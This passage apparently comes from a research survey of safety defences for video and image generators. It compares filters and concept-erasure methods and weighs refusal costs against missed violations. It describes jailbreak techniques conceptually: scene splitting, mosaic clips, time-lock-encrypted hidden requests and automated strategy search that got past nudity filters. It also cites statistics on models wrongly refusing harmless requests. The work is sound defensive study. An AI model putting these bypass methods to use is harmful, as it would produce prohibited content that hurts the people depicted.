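The rates in the top row are suspiciously high. Three other teams measured rates less than half as high for plain requests on Sora 2. For pornography, Zou and colleagues report 96% on Sora 2, while Peng and colleagues found 4%. Kling's undefended rate of 75.5% in the T2VShield paper is about twice what other teams found. The judges may have been stricter about what counts as safe, or the researchers may have accessed the services through a route with weaker filters. Either way, the ranking of the defences is more trustworthy than the reported drops in those rates.

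On 50 descriptions of real-world unsafe videos from the SafeWatch collection, the attack success rate was 20% to 48% without TrajShield and under 6% with it. Veo and Sora 2 produced no unsafe videos with TrajShield, although zero successes in 50 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

Predicting the sequence helps only if the rewriting works. When the team removed the rewriting stage on Kling, the ASR for sequential action rose from 12% to 64%, compared with 28% with no defence. This is probably because a prompt that spells out every stage of an event guides the generator better than the original did, which is also how scene splitting works. The defence's success also depends on the language model behind it, as the ASR for gore ranged from 16% to 42% across five models.

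### Steering the generator away from a concept

Other defences leave the user's words alone and change the numbers that the generator computes from them. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats the list of numbers that encodes each word as a direction in space. The operator supplies phrases for the forbidden concept, and their encodings define a set of forbidden directions. SAFREE then removes each word of the prompt in turn and measures how far the rest lies from those directions. If removing a word increases the distance by an unusual amount, that word probably expresses the concept.

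SAFREE does not delete such a word, because gaps in a prompt lower the quality of the result. It removes only the part of the word's encoding that lies along the forbidden directions. In simplified form,

new encoding = (I − P) × old encoding

where P picks out the forbidden part and I leaves everything as it is. Suppose an encoding had only two numbers, one for bursting and one for balloons, and the word "pop" had the encoding (0.9, 0.4). Afterwards it would be (0, 0.4), and the generator would still get a balloon. SAFREE also damps related features in the latent block, and it applies the changed encoding for more rounds when the prompt needed a larger change.

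SAFREE needs no retraining, and Yoon and colleagues point out that even gibberish prompts have to pass through the text encoder. They built the method for image generators and extended it to two video generators. However, it has nothing to remove when a prompt only implies the harmful content.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, also adjust the encoded prompt, then keep steering while the clip takes shape. In every round, the network estimates the noise to remove. Let ε₀ be its estimate without a prompt, εₚ its estimate with the user's prompt, and ε꜀ its estimate with the forbidden concept as the prompt. VideoEraser uses

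ε = ε₀ + w × [(εₚ − ε₀) − μ × (ε꜀ − ε₀)]

The first bracketed term pulls the video towards the request, and the second pushes it away from the concept. The weight w scales the whole correction, and μ scales the push. VideoEraser applies the push only when the request and the concept lead to similar estimates. It averages the adjustment over all frames so that the balloon doesn't vanish from one frame and return in the next.

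The results depend on how specific the concept is. On AnimateDiff, an open model, a detector recognised target celebrities in 59.6% of videos without the defence and 5.0% with it. For artists' styles the rate fell only from 93% to 55%, and the average score for violence fell from 75.7% to 42.7%. Violence is harder to define than a face because it takes many forms, such as brawls, shootings and slaps, and an operator cannot name them all. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts are harder.

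Other teams have since rerun both methods. Each percentage in the table measures harmful output, though the teams used different requests and judges.

| Test | No defence | SAFREE | VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff, five kinds of harm (Xu and colleagues) | 72.9% | 48.9% | 37.9% |
| CogVideoX, benchmark requests (Liang, Liu and colleagues) | 55.6% | 55.3% | not tested |
| CogVideo, benchmark requests (Liang, Qiu and colleagues) | 62.1% | 36.5% | 31.1% |
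| CogVideoX-5B, nudity (Liao and colleagues) | 39.9% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| HunyuanVideo, nudity (Liao and colleagues) | 61.6% | 55.3% | 34.7% |

SAFREE's effect ranges from none to a reduction of more than half, even on closely related generators. Some of this variation must come from how each team adapted it, because a method that works inside the generator has to be re-engineered for each model. Liang, Liu and colleagues considered SAFREE hard to apply to Open-Sora, but a later paper involving some of the same researchers reports a result for it on that model.

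The nudity figures come from Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, who trained small modules and inserted them into the network. A gate between 0 and 1 controls each module's strength:

gate = (where in the frame) × (when in the process) × (whether the prompt is relevant)

Because the factors multiply, the module stays almost inactive unless all three are high. Factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a gate value of only 0.08. This should keep the word "beach" from triggering a correction when everyone in the clip is dressed. When the gate opens, the module steers towards a harmless substitute, such as a clothed person in place of a naked one. On the same prompts as in the last two rows of the table, CleanVideo left nudity in 6.4% and 7.9% of videos. Liao and colleagues say the approach suits concepts with clear visual boundaries and an obvious substitute. It is hard to see what the substitute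 for misinformation would be.

### Damping the generator's attention

SAFREE, VideoEraser and CleanVideo all need someone to name the forbidden concept. In *SafeCA*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead look for signs that a prompt is affecting the generator in an unusual way. They use the network's cross-attention weights, which determine how much each region of the video draws on each word of the prompt. When they compared 128 harmless prompts with 128 jailbreak prompts, the weights for the two groups grew further apart as denoising went on, most clearly in the deeper layers.

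SafeCA first runs harmless prompts and records the normal range of these weights in 16 of the 28 layers over the first 60 rounds. During later use, it computes how many standard deviations a word's weight lies above the harmless average. Call this z, and let τ be the highest value it tolerates. If z exceeds τ, SafeCA multiplies the word's influence by

exp(−0.7 × (z − τ))

A word that exceeds the limit by 2 keeps about a quarter of its influence. Two more steps keep the weights within the normal range and move the overall pattern back towards harmless patterns. The system can also identify which words triggered an alarm, so that an operator can remove them from a prompt for a closed commercial model.

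SafeCA treats unusual weights as a sign of danger, which is only roughly right. An odd but innocent prompt may also produce unusual weights, and a jailbreak made of ordinary words may produce normal ones. The team admits that coverage may be limited for prompts whose harmful meaning is spread over time, and many of the newer attacks use such prompts.

### Stopping a half-made video

An earlier proposal inspected the clip during denoising, without changing the prompt or the network. For *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first had to build a data set, since none existed for generated video. They ran prompts from 4chan and Lexica through an open model, removed duplicates and failures, and kept 2,112 candidate videos. They recruited 600 people online to label the videos, and used the labels from the 403 who passed an attention check to identify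 937 unsafe videos.

The team's method, Latent Variable Defense, uses the fact that a diffusion model can produce a rough preview of the finished clip at any round by subtracting all the noise it currently estimates. Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 50 rounds. The system stops generation if enough of the early classifiers detect unsafe content. The table shows the best setting for each number of rounds on MagicTime, one of three open models in the study. The last row shows a filter for finished clips, adapted from image moderation.

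| Rounds before the decision | Time spent | Unsafe clips caught | Harmless clips passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 5 s | 91% | 90% |
| 5 of 50 | 8 s | 87% | 95% |
| 10 of 50 | 17 s | 84% | 99% |
| 20 of 50 | 34 s | 99% | 98% |
| All 50, filter on the finished clip | 85 s | 98% | 56% |

Stopping after five rounds gives the tenfold saving reported in the paper, with about 90% accuracy. The saving applies only to clips the system stops, so it matters most to a service that receives many unsafe requests. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe, deciding after three rounds would stop 9 of them and 99 harmless ones. Waiting for 20 rounds would stop all 10 and about 20 harmless ones.

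The method is now mainly of historical interest. Its classifiers fit only one generator, and the team trained 250 for each model, so every upgrade would require training a new set. All three generators were based on Stable Diffusion, an image model, and their output was crude by current standards. On VideoCrafter, the preview after one round was too chaotic for the classifiers to judge reliably. Still, no later defence in this group can save a service the cost of generating a clip that turns out badly.

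### What the defences cost in time and quality

Liang, Qiu and colleagues compared SafeCA with four other defences on 280 requests from T2VSafetyBench, where the attack success rate without any defence was 54.3%. They also ran 100 harmless prompts and measured how similar the defended videos were to the undefended ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Defence | ASR that remains | Reported time per video | Similarity on harmless prompts |
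|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword detection | 45.4% | 0.02 s | 1.00 |
| VideoEraser | 43.3% | 673 s | 0.11 |
| SAFREE | 39.6% | 545 s | 0.19 |
| T2VShield | 29.7% | 17 s | 0.38 |
| SafeCA | 23.9% | 0.1 s | 0.34 |

SafeCA's lead over T2VShield may not be real. The 29.7% comes from T2VShield's ablation, which tested prompt cleaning without the video check, and the complete system did better in T2VShield's own tests. The defences were much closer together on 300 descriptions from SafeWatch, which are openly harmful requests that even a word list can often block. SafeCA left 13.3%, T2VShield 15.0%, VideoEraser 15.3%, SAFREE 16.7% and keyword detection 19.3%, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

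The times for SAFREE and VideoEraser probably include generating the video. Xu and colleagues report that VideoEraser takes 1.4 times as long as ordinary generation, and that computing the noise estimates in parallel removes the difference. Liao and colleagues found that CleanVideo lengthened a test run from 43 to 47 minutes. T2VShield's 17 seconds are added to generation time, since they come from a separate language model and video check. At a million clips a day, T2VShield would need about 200 data-centre chips running constantly, ten times as many as SafeLens would need to check the same clips, assuming comparable hardware.

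A video with a low similarity score can still be of good quality. SafeCA changed harmless clips considerably, but they flickered no more than the undefended ones. SAFREE and VideoEraser, however, more than tripled the measure of change between frames. Removing one concept can also damage others. When VideoEraser erased an object, a detector found unrelated objects in 60.1% of the videos that should have shown them, down from 71.8%.

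TrajShield had almost no effect on 300 prompts about everyday activities. On Sora 2, the average match between prompt and video was 0.715 without it and 0.716 with it. But everyday activities rarely come close to breaking a content rule, and the average doesn't show how TrajShield affects legitimate requests that do, such as one for a safety film about balloons and sharp objects.

Retraining the generator harms video quality the most. Liang, Liu and colleagues trained CogVideoX to answer harmful prompts with a warning screen and, separately, to forget harmful footage. Both methods cut the ASR to about zero but made the model much worse at harmless prompts. Its distance from real video, on a standard measure where lower is better, rose from 475 to 1,268 with the warnings and to 1,470 with forgetting. On Open-Sora, the same methods left ASRs of 34.3% and 45.2%, respectively.

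When a defence silently alters a prompt or concept, the user may think that the generator is poor, whereas a refusal at least shows that a filter acted. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which presents another erasure method for open video models, warns that the technique could suppress harmless or socially important content. It calls for audits and for openness about which concepts an operator has restricted.

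### Tests against attackers who know the defence

Nearly all of these results come from stored attacks, meaning prompts that someone wrote or optimised without the defence in place. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Attackers on a real service can use feedback from the defended system to revise their prompts, and tests with a fixed list of prompts don't capture this.

| Defence | What it faced | Adaptive? | Judge |
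|---|---|---|---|
| T2VShield | benchmark requests, SafeWatch descriptions | no | GPT-4o, people |
| TrajShield | plain requests, DACA, SceneSplit, SPARK, one image attack | no | GPT-4o, three annotators |
| SafeCA | benchmark requests, DACA, T2V-OptJail, two adapted attacks | no | GPT-4o, people |
| VideoEraser | prompts from four image attacks | no | GPT-4o, detectors |
| Latent Variable Defense | prompts from one image attack | no | labels from participants and the team |
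| CleanVideo | prompts from one image attack, two attacks on the defended system | yes | nudity detector |

Testing a defence only on stored attack prompts can make it look stronger than it is, as the CleanVideo test suggests. On the smaller version of CogVideoX, these prompts produced nudity 3.5% of the time. Liao and colleagues then ran two attacks that try to recover an erased concept with full access to the defended system, and the unsafe rates rose to 22% and 28%. For an earlier erasure method, the rate rose from 5.8% to 27% and 33%. A customer who can only submit prompts has much less access, so the true rate for a commercial service probably lies between the stored-prompt and full-access results. That range is wide, and no comparable measurement exists for T2VShield, TrajShield or SafeCA.

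Some defences seem easier to adapt to than others. TrajShield depends on a language model's prediction of what the generator will do, so an attacker would look for scenes where the prediction is wrong. Against SafeCA, an attacker would look for wordings that keep every weight within the normal range. Both attacks might fail, but researchers have not yet tried them.

In all of these studies, the team that built the defence also chose the judge. Using GPT-4o follows the T2VSafetyBench procedure, which leaves less room to pick a favourable judge, and human assessors usually gave similar totals. For TrajShield, the human and AI figures differed by at most about 1.5 points. The T2VShield team also tested GPT-4o as an output filter, using the benchmark's own procedure and cut-off, with GPT-4o as the judge. The filter should have removed almost every video that the judge would count, but the ASR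 fell only from 55.6% to 47.2%. Either the procedures differed in some way, or GPT-4o's verdict on the same video varies considerably between runs.

The field is also small. Siyuan Liang is an author of the defences T2VShield and SafeCA and of the attack T2V-OptJail. Inside knowledge of the attack helps in building a defence, but it does not provide an independent test.

### Models that run on the user's own computer

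All these defences assume that the service controls the computer running the generator. Pang and colleagues state this in their threat model, which covers only black-box attacks. The assumption fails for open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware.

T2VShield and TrajShield run before the generator, and someone running the model at home can skip them. SAFREE, VideoEraser, SafeCA and Latent Variable Defense add steps to the denoising code, which works without them. CleanVideo adds modules to a network but leaves its original parameters unchanged, so removing the modules restores the original model. Liao and colleagues therefore claim protection only while the protected pipeline remains intact. Output filters are just as easy to leave out.

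Retraining is different because it changes the parameters that people download. A user could still train the missing concept back in with suitable footage or, more simply, keep an older copy. Developers cannot recall the copies of CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo, Wan and Open-Sora already in circulation, and few people would swap a working generator for a version that makes worse videos of everything.

The experiments on open models therefore apply to companies that host those models for customers. A host can install any of these defences, and its customers then face the same obstacles as users of any commercial service. When people run the model themselves, the developer's main technical influence is its choice of training footage before release. Xu and colleagues consider retraining an existing model on filtered data too expensive to be practical, so that choice is hard to revise afterwards.

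## Why moderation rules are brittle

Every filter approximates a written rule. The filter is brittle if a small change to a request changes its decision but not the correct answer under the rule. Attackers look for such changes, but much of the mismatch between filter and rule arises earlier, when a company turns the rule into software.

### From a written rule to a cut-off

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "Impersonating an individual (living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Anyone applying this rule would have to establish that a video portrays a particular individual, that it comes with no disclosure that it is artificial, and that its maker wants to deceive viewers. The policy also allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

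Software needs a simpler definition. The nearest category that Google Cloud lists for Veo's filters is "Celebrity", which covers requests for a photorealistic representation of a prominent person. The category doesn't depend on disclosure or intent to deceive, so it includes a clearly labelled parody of a president and a documentary re-enactment. It also requires the person to be prominent, which the policy doesn't mention, so it excludes a fraudster's fake video of a neighbour, though another filter might stop that video.

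The qualifiers are also missing for violence. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* bar "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional" and add that context matters, but the description of Veo's violence category is just "Violent content". The filters may use fuller definitions internally, but outsiders can't check.

Moderation filters also lack information about consent. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer reports that Gemini Omni Flash would not generate an artist's likeness despite a signed licence from the artist. This is one customer's account, but the problem is general because a video doesn't show whether the person in it has signed a contract. For Veo, Google Cloud handles such cases with an allowlist of approved projects, which moves the decision out of the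 filter.

Even a rule about "public figures" depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI said at Sora 2's launch that the service did not support text-to-video generation of public figures. Three weeks later, MPR News (2025) reported that users had recreated the late Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams. OpenAI's working definition evidently excluded at least some dead people, whom Google's policy explicitly mentions.

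Once developers have defined unsafe content, they collect examples for people to label, but the labelers disagree. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that raters from diverse backgrounds flagged generated images that reflected social biases, while experts rated the same images safe. For some violent images, the experts objected instead.

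Developers can settle disagreements among labellers by majority vote. If three of five labellers see a satirical clip about a religious leader as a joke and two see it as an insult, the clip gets the label "allowed", the same as a clip that all five found harmless. The objections are then missing from the classifier's training data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, acknowledges this conflict between majority votes and minority opinions. It also reports that much of the classifier's data came from a US-centric context and that the categories were designed to fit that data. A classifier trained on such data will probably do worse on other languages and on gestures or symbols with local meanings. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), a study of hate speech, found that training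 labellers may improve agreement but removes meaningful differences in interpretation.

Some labels are wrong. *VModA* (2025), which presents an image moderation system, found harmless pictures labelled as pornography because they were frames from pornographic videos.

A classifier trained on examples of allowed and prohibited content learns whatever separates the two sets, which may not be the distinction in the rule. For the first Sora, OpenAI wanted to reject realistic images of children but allow drawn or animated ones. In a test on nearly 5,000 images, the classifier flagged 97.9% of the realistic children, but it also flagged 323 of the 1,050 fictitious ones (31%), which the rule allowed.

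The classifier returns a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the service refuses. OpenAI set stricter cut-offs for images that users uploaded to Sora than for text prompts, and still stricter ones for videos in its public Explore section, so one sentence in a policy became several rules in practice. The language model that rewrote Sora's prompts also removed the names of public figures, which avoided some decisions.

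### What a video can show a filter

Better classifiers and more careful labelling would repair some of these losses, but others cannot be repaired because the video does not contain the information needed to decide the case.

| What decides whether the video breaks the rule | Examples | What a filter would need |
|---|---|---|
| A single frame | nudity, severe wounds | an image classifier and enough frames |
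| The order of the frames | a theft, an insult made by cutting between scenes | a model that relates the scenes to each other |
| Facts outside the video | fake news, an unlicensed likeness | records of events, contracts and permissions |
| The viewer's culture | religious satire, sexual suggestion | a decision about whose standard applies |

Many rules belong in more than one row. Blood is visible in a frame, but whether the violence is gratuitous depends on the story and the audience.

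OpenAI's example for the third row is a protest scene. The scene may be part of a film, but someone can also present it as a real current event. The company wrote that preventing every problem of this kind was neither practical nor advisable.

The difficulty in the third row also affects published success rates. Miao and colleagues define the public-figures category of T2VSafetyBench as the unauthorised use of a likeness, but their judge is given no information about authorisation, so in effect it treats every use as unauthorised. They also warn that their human reviewers' cultural background may have biased the ratings, which is the difficulty in the fourth row.

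### What a cut-off costs

Even for a rule that a filter can check, every cut-off trades missed violations against wrongful refusals. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, break a rule. A filter that catches 95% of them stops 4,750. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 995,000 harmless requests, it refuses 9,950 of those. In general, if π is the share of requests that break the rule, s the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

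share of refusals that are correct = πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

which here is 32%. Two refusals in three are mistakes, although the filter is right about 99% of requests. The next table adds a more lenient and a stricter cut-off, also with invented numbers.

| Cut-off | Violations caught | Harmless requests blocked | Correct refusals | Wrongful refusals | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 995 | 1,000 |
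| Middle | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 250 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 4,950 | 49,750 | 50 |

Moving from lenient to middle costs about 12 wrongful refusals for each extra violation stopped. Moving from middle to strict costs 199. Which cut-off is right depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a wrongful refusal. If it is k times as bad, the service should refuse a request whenever the probability p that it breaks the rule satisfies

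p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

When k is 20, the service should refuse anything with more than about a 5% chance of being a violation, and the middle of the three cut-offs is best. For sexual material involving children, k is so large that almost any number of wrongful refusals is worth accepting, which is a good reason to tolerate a classifier that flags 31% of drawn children.

Jailbreaks such as scene splitting, which lower a request's score, push a service towards the expensive end of the table.

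### How often services refuse harmless requests

Few companies publish both how much unsafe content their filters catch and how much harmless content they block. OpenAI did for Sora 2, whose output filters blocked 95.1% of unsafe videos in the violence category and 3% of harmless ones. In the million requests above, those rates would mean 4,755 correct refusals and 29,850 wrongful ones. The number of wrongful refusals would probably be lower in practice, because the test prompts came from people trying to defeat the filters, and harmless videos made from such prompts are likely to be closer to breaking the rules than ordinary videos are. Across categories, the share of harmless videos blocked ranged from 0.9% for extremism and hate to 5.4% for self-harm, where the filters were strictest.

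A filter's precision, the share of its refusals that are correct, can be much higher in a test than in use. OpenAI tested the first Sora's filter against deceptive election content on about 500 synthetic prompts and reported that it caught 98.2% of violations with 88.8% precision. OpenAI did not say what share of the prompts were violations, but if half were, the filter wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service where 0.5% of requests are violations would refuse 25 harmless requests for every violation it caught. This estimate is pessimistic because ordinary requests are easier to distinguish from violations than test prompts are, but precision in use would still be far below 88.8%.

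Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured wrongful refusals by image generators with *OVERT*, a set of 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in Minecraft. They ran 1,800 of these and 1,785 harmful prompts through Imagen 3, DALL·E 3, FLUX1.1-Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across models and types of harm, safer responses to harmful prompts tended to go with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

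The software around a model affected refusals as much as the model itself. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of prompts about the privacy of individuals through its developer interface and 88.0% through ChatGPT, while Imagen 3 refused 36.0%. These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because Cheng and colleagues selected prompts that another model tended to refuse. All the generators they tested now have successors. They also found that rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed what the user had asked for.

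Moderation systems still wrongly refuse some requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Some refusals in that test disappeared on a second try. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) reports similar inconsistency in Gemini, which sometimes refused lawful medical images and sometimes accepted the identical request. Outcomes near the cut-off are partly random, which frustrates honest users and helps attackers who keep trying.

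OpenAI's documentation for its newer image system, ChatGPT Images 2.5, reports that users would have seen an unsafe image in 1.09% of adversarial tests, down from 1.64% for the previous version. The difference is too small to rule out chance. The documentation gives no figure for how often the system refused harmless requests.

### Forbidden results from permitted parts

In *LLM Censorship*, a study of filters on language models, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters face limits that tuning cannot remove.

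Under Rice's theorem (1953), no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So no filter can recognise every harmful program from its code. Glukhov and colleagues note that, strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

Their second result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, such as a cipher, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the user can decode it. For any permitted output and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden output into the permitted one, so the permitted output might be the forbidden one in disguise. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user has must therefore forbid both. The same reasoning applies to every output, so a consistent filter must allow either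 everything or nothing.

The third result needs no codes. A user requests harmless parts e₁ to eₙ in separate conversations and puts them together according to a plan S:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

The filter checks each part, but the forbidden result exists only on the user's computer, where the parts are combined. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt, and their examples are malicious programs built from harmless functions. The attacker has to know how to combine the parts, and parts that are too small are useless. For example, someone who can only get single letters from a model must already know a recipe to spell it out.

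These proofs are about text and apply unevenly to video. The first hardly matters because a video generator runs for a fixed number of rounds, so a service can always generate the clip and check it. The second requires a model that will scramble its output on request. Current video generators are poor at following instructions that exact, and a service could refuse clips that look like static without inconveniencing many people.

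Mosaic prompts carry over much better. A user could request one clip of a child with a balloon and another of rubber scraps on a lawn, then join them in an ordinary editing program, so a filter that checks whole videos never receives the finished one. The plan is also easy to know, since it is just the order of the scenes. But the joined film only implies that the balloon burst, because neither clip shows it. That may be all the attacker wants if the rule depends on the order of events. If the rule is about what a frame shows, such as nudity, joining harmless clips never produces the forbidden image.

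### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved limits that come from a filter having less computing time than the model. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that its maker can solve at once but that takes everyone else a long, fixed amount of work. The puzzle they use is to find

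r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means squaring r over and over, t times, and keeping the remainder after division by n. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Multiplying 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 20, the remainder of 2¹⁰ on division by 20 is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With enormous primes and a very large t, the shortcut still takes a moment and the long way takes as many steps as the maker chose.

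An attacker can encrypt a forbidden request using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted text in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and carries out the request. Ball and colleagues prove that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish such prompts from ordinary ones, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

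The theorem shows that models with this weakness exist, but not that any model in use is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum software that had seemed theoretical.

For video services, the theorem is mostly a warning by analogy, because a company has no reason to build a generator that decodes hidden puzzles. The nearest real case is a generator inferring an event that the prompt doesn't state, and text models that use far less compute than the generator can already predict many of those events.

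A second theorem covers output filters and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that the harm in an output is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. An open wound on screen is close to that case, so the theorem is more relevant to deception, where the harm depends on facts that are not in the video. They also extend their argument to defences that rewrite prompts, again for models built to exploit the weakness. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That follows as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but it gives no estimate of how much harm a given filter prevents.

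### Measures that work where classifiers fail

A filter can be imperfect and still remove most misuse. In the example, the middle cut-off reduces 5,000 violations to 250. The impossibility proofs do not change that figure, because they concern what a determined attacker can always find, and most people who break a rule are not determined attackers. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating moderation as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, as in other areas where perfect protection is impossible. Google's allowlist for celebrity likenesses is one such access control.

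Account bans make an unreliable filter more effective because an attacker has to get past it repeatedly. If a service suspends an account after three refusals, an attacker whose requests succeed 40% of the time gets an average of 3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2 forbidden videos before suspension. Without the ban, a hundred attempts would produce an average of 40. But a user whose harmless requests are wrongly refused 1% of the time has a 32% chance of being suspended within 200 requests. Counting refusals over a short period is much fairer to honest users. With a limit of four refusals in 20 requests, the attacker still gets fewer than three videos on average, while the honest user has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching the limit in any given 20 requests.

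Mistaken refusals cluster on certain users. A director of horror films, for example, may be refused repeatedly for legitimate work, so suspensions need human review and a way to appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes such a system. Automated checks and human reviewers look for misuse, including attempts to bypass safety protections, and Google notifies users of confirmed violations. Repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the product or the whole Google account, which the user can appeal.

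Suspensions work less well against attackers who do their trial and error elsewhere. The image-based attack DIVA, for instance, submits only one request per forbidden video, so it generates few refusals to count. A service that logs finished videos can still recheck them with a better filter or trace a reported clip. OpenAI built an internal search tool for Sora that could match a video to the service. A log could also reveal a mosaic if one account requests all the parts. Request limits mainly slow attacks that learn from each result.

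Provenance marks, which record that a video is AI-generated, help with rules that depend on facts outside the video. A filter can't tell whether a user will present a protest scene as news, but viewers can see from a visible watermark that the scene is artificial, whatever the user claims. Sora 2 added a moving watermark to downloads and attached C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin. Metadata can disappear when a website re-encodes a file. Artists complained about the first Sora's visible watermark, so OpenAI let paying users of that version download videos without it. Marks also don't prevent harm that doesn't depend on deception, such as the harm a sexual video does to a real person even if every viewer knows it is fake.

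OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that Sora users who registered their own likeness decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video that showed their likeness, including other people's drafts, and delete or report it. These controls protect only people who have registered. For everyone else, the service still needs a classifier to recognise that a video shows a real person.

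## How well deployed filters have held up since 2024

Sora users could control their registered likenesses for less than seven months before OpenAI withdrew the product in April 2026. Outsiders have little time to observe how well a service's filters hold up when it changes or closes this quickly.

Almost nobody has published a study that measures durability by repeating one attack on a video service every few months, or by testing successive versions of a service with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. The nearest substitute is to compare papers that tested the same product. Plain requests to the first version of Kling succeeded 29% of the time in T2V-OptJail's tests, 37% in SceneSplit's and 35% in BSB's. These results show no clear improvement, but the three teams used different judges and samples of requests, which could hide a real change of several percentage points.

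The evidence is better for image generators, which rely on similar filters.

### One attack on successive image generators

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company White Circle tested image services from OpenAI and Google with an automated black-box attack. The attack searches for strategies, which are general instructions for wording requests, whereas many earlier attacks keep editing one blocked request. A language model writes prompts according to each strategy, the service makes three pictures per prompt, and an AI judge scores them. The software then revises the strategies, favouring those that scored highest. After 2,500 pictures, the team stopped revising and used the best strategies for another 1,500 pictures.

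Blocking known prompts does little against this attack, because a strategy can produce any number of new ones. However, the attack requests 4,000 pictures from one service and most of its prompts fail, so a limit on refusals per account could detect it.

The main test covered female nudity, which all the services forbid. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of its three pictures showed explicit nudity and a person confirmed it. With the best strategies, 13.3% of prompts succeeded on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Because one explicit picture out of three was enough, the share of explicit pictures on DALL·E 3 was between 4.4% and 13.3%.

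OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and White Circle repeated the test. The results appear in EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

Both rates more than doubled. The earlier rates are each based on at most 500 prompts. If the later ones are based on a similar number, chance alone probably doesn't explain either increase, though the evidence is weaker for OpenAI's. The uncertainty is larger than the usual formula gives, because the prompts come from a handful of strategies and are not independent. A second search on the same model might also find better or worse strategies, and each published rate for a commercial service comes from a single search.

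How to interpret the rates also depends on whether White Circle reused its old strategies on the new models or searched again for each one. If it reused them, the later models are more vulnerable to attacks that already existed. If it searched again, the rates measure what a patient attacker can find against each model, which is closer to the risk a company faces.

According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suggested two explanations. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put capability ahead of security. Neither has been proved, but the first fits what OpenAI has published. OpenAI says the safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.5 have the same foundations as the previous version's, with additions for new risks, and it advertised better instruction-following. If the filters let through the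 same share of prompts and pictures but the generator turns more indirect prompts into what the attacker wanted, the attack success rate rises. The companies could test this by running each new generator behind the old filters and each old generator behind the new ones.

OpenAI's own adversarial tests, by contrast, found slightly fewer unsafe images from the same release than from the previous version, though the difference could be due to chance. The two results may both be right, because OpenAI tested for several kinds of harm across the whole ChatGPT product, while White Circle looked for nudity and let its software adapt to each model. White Circle also tested Flare, the faster of two variants. The other, Sunburst, which Willison (2026) thinks is stronger, may behave differently.

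White Circle's retest results are already out of date for ChatGPT's users, because the model it tested was the newest for about two months. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September and ChatGPT Images 2.6 on November 4, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*.

### Stricter on nudity, looser on violence

The preprint also allows a comparison over a longer period between two OpenAI models, DALL·E 3 from 2023 and GPT-Image-2 from 2026. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested four more kinds of harm. For most of these, they estimated the success rate by multiplying the AI judge's rate by the share of its verdicts that people confirmed in a sample.

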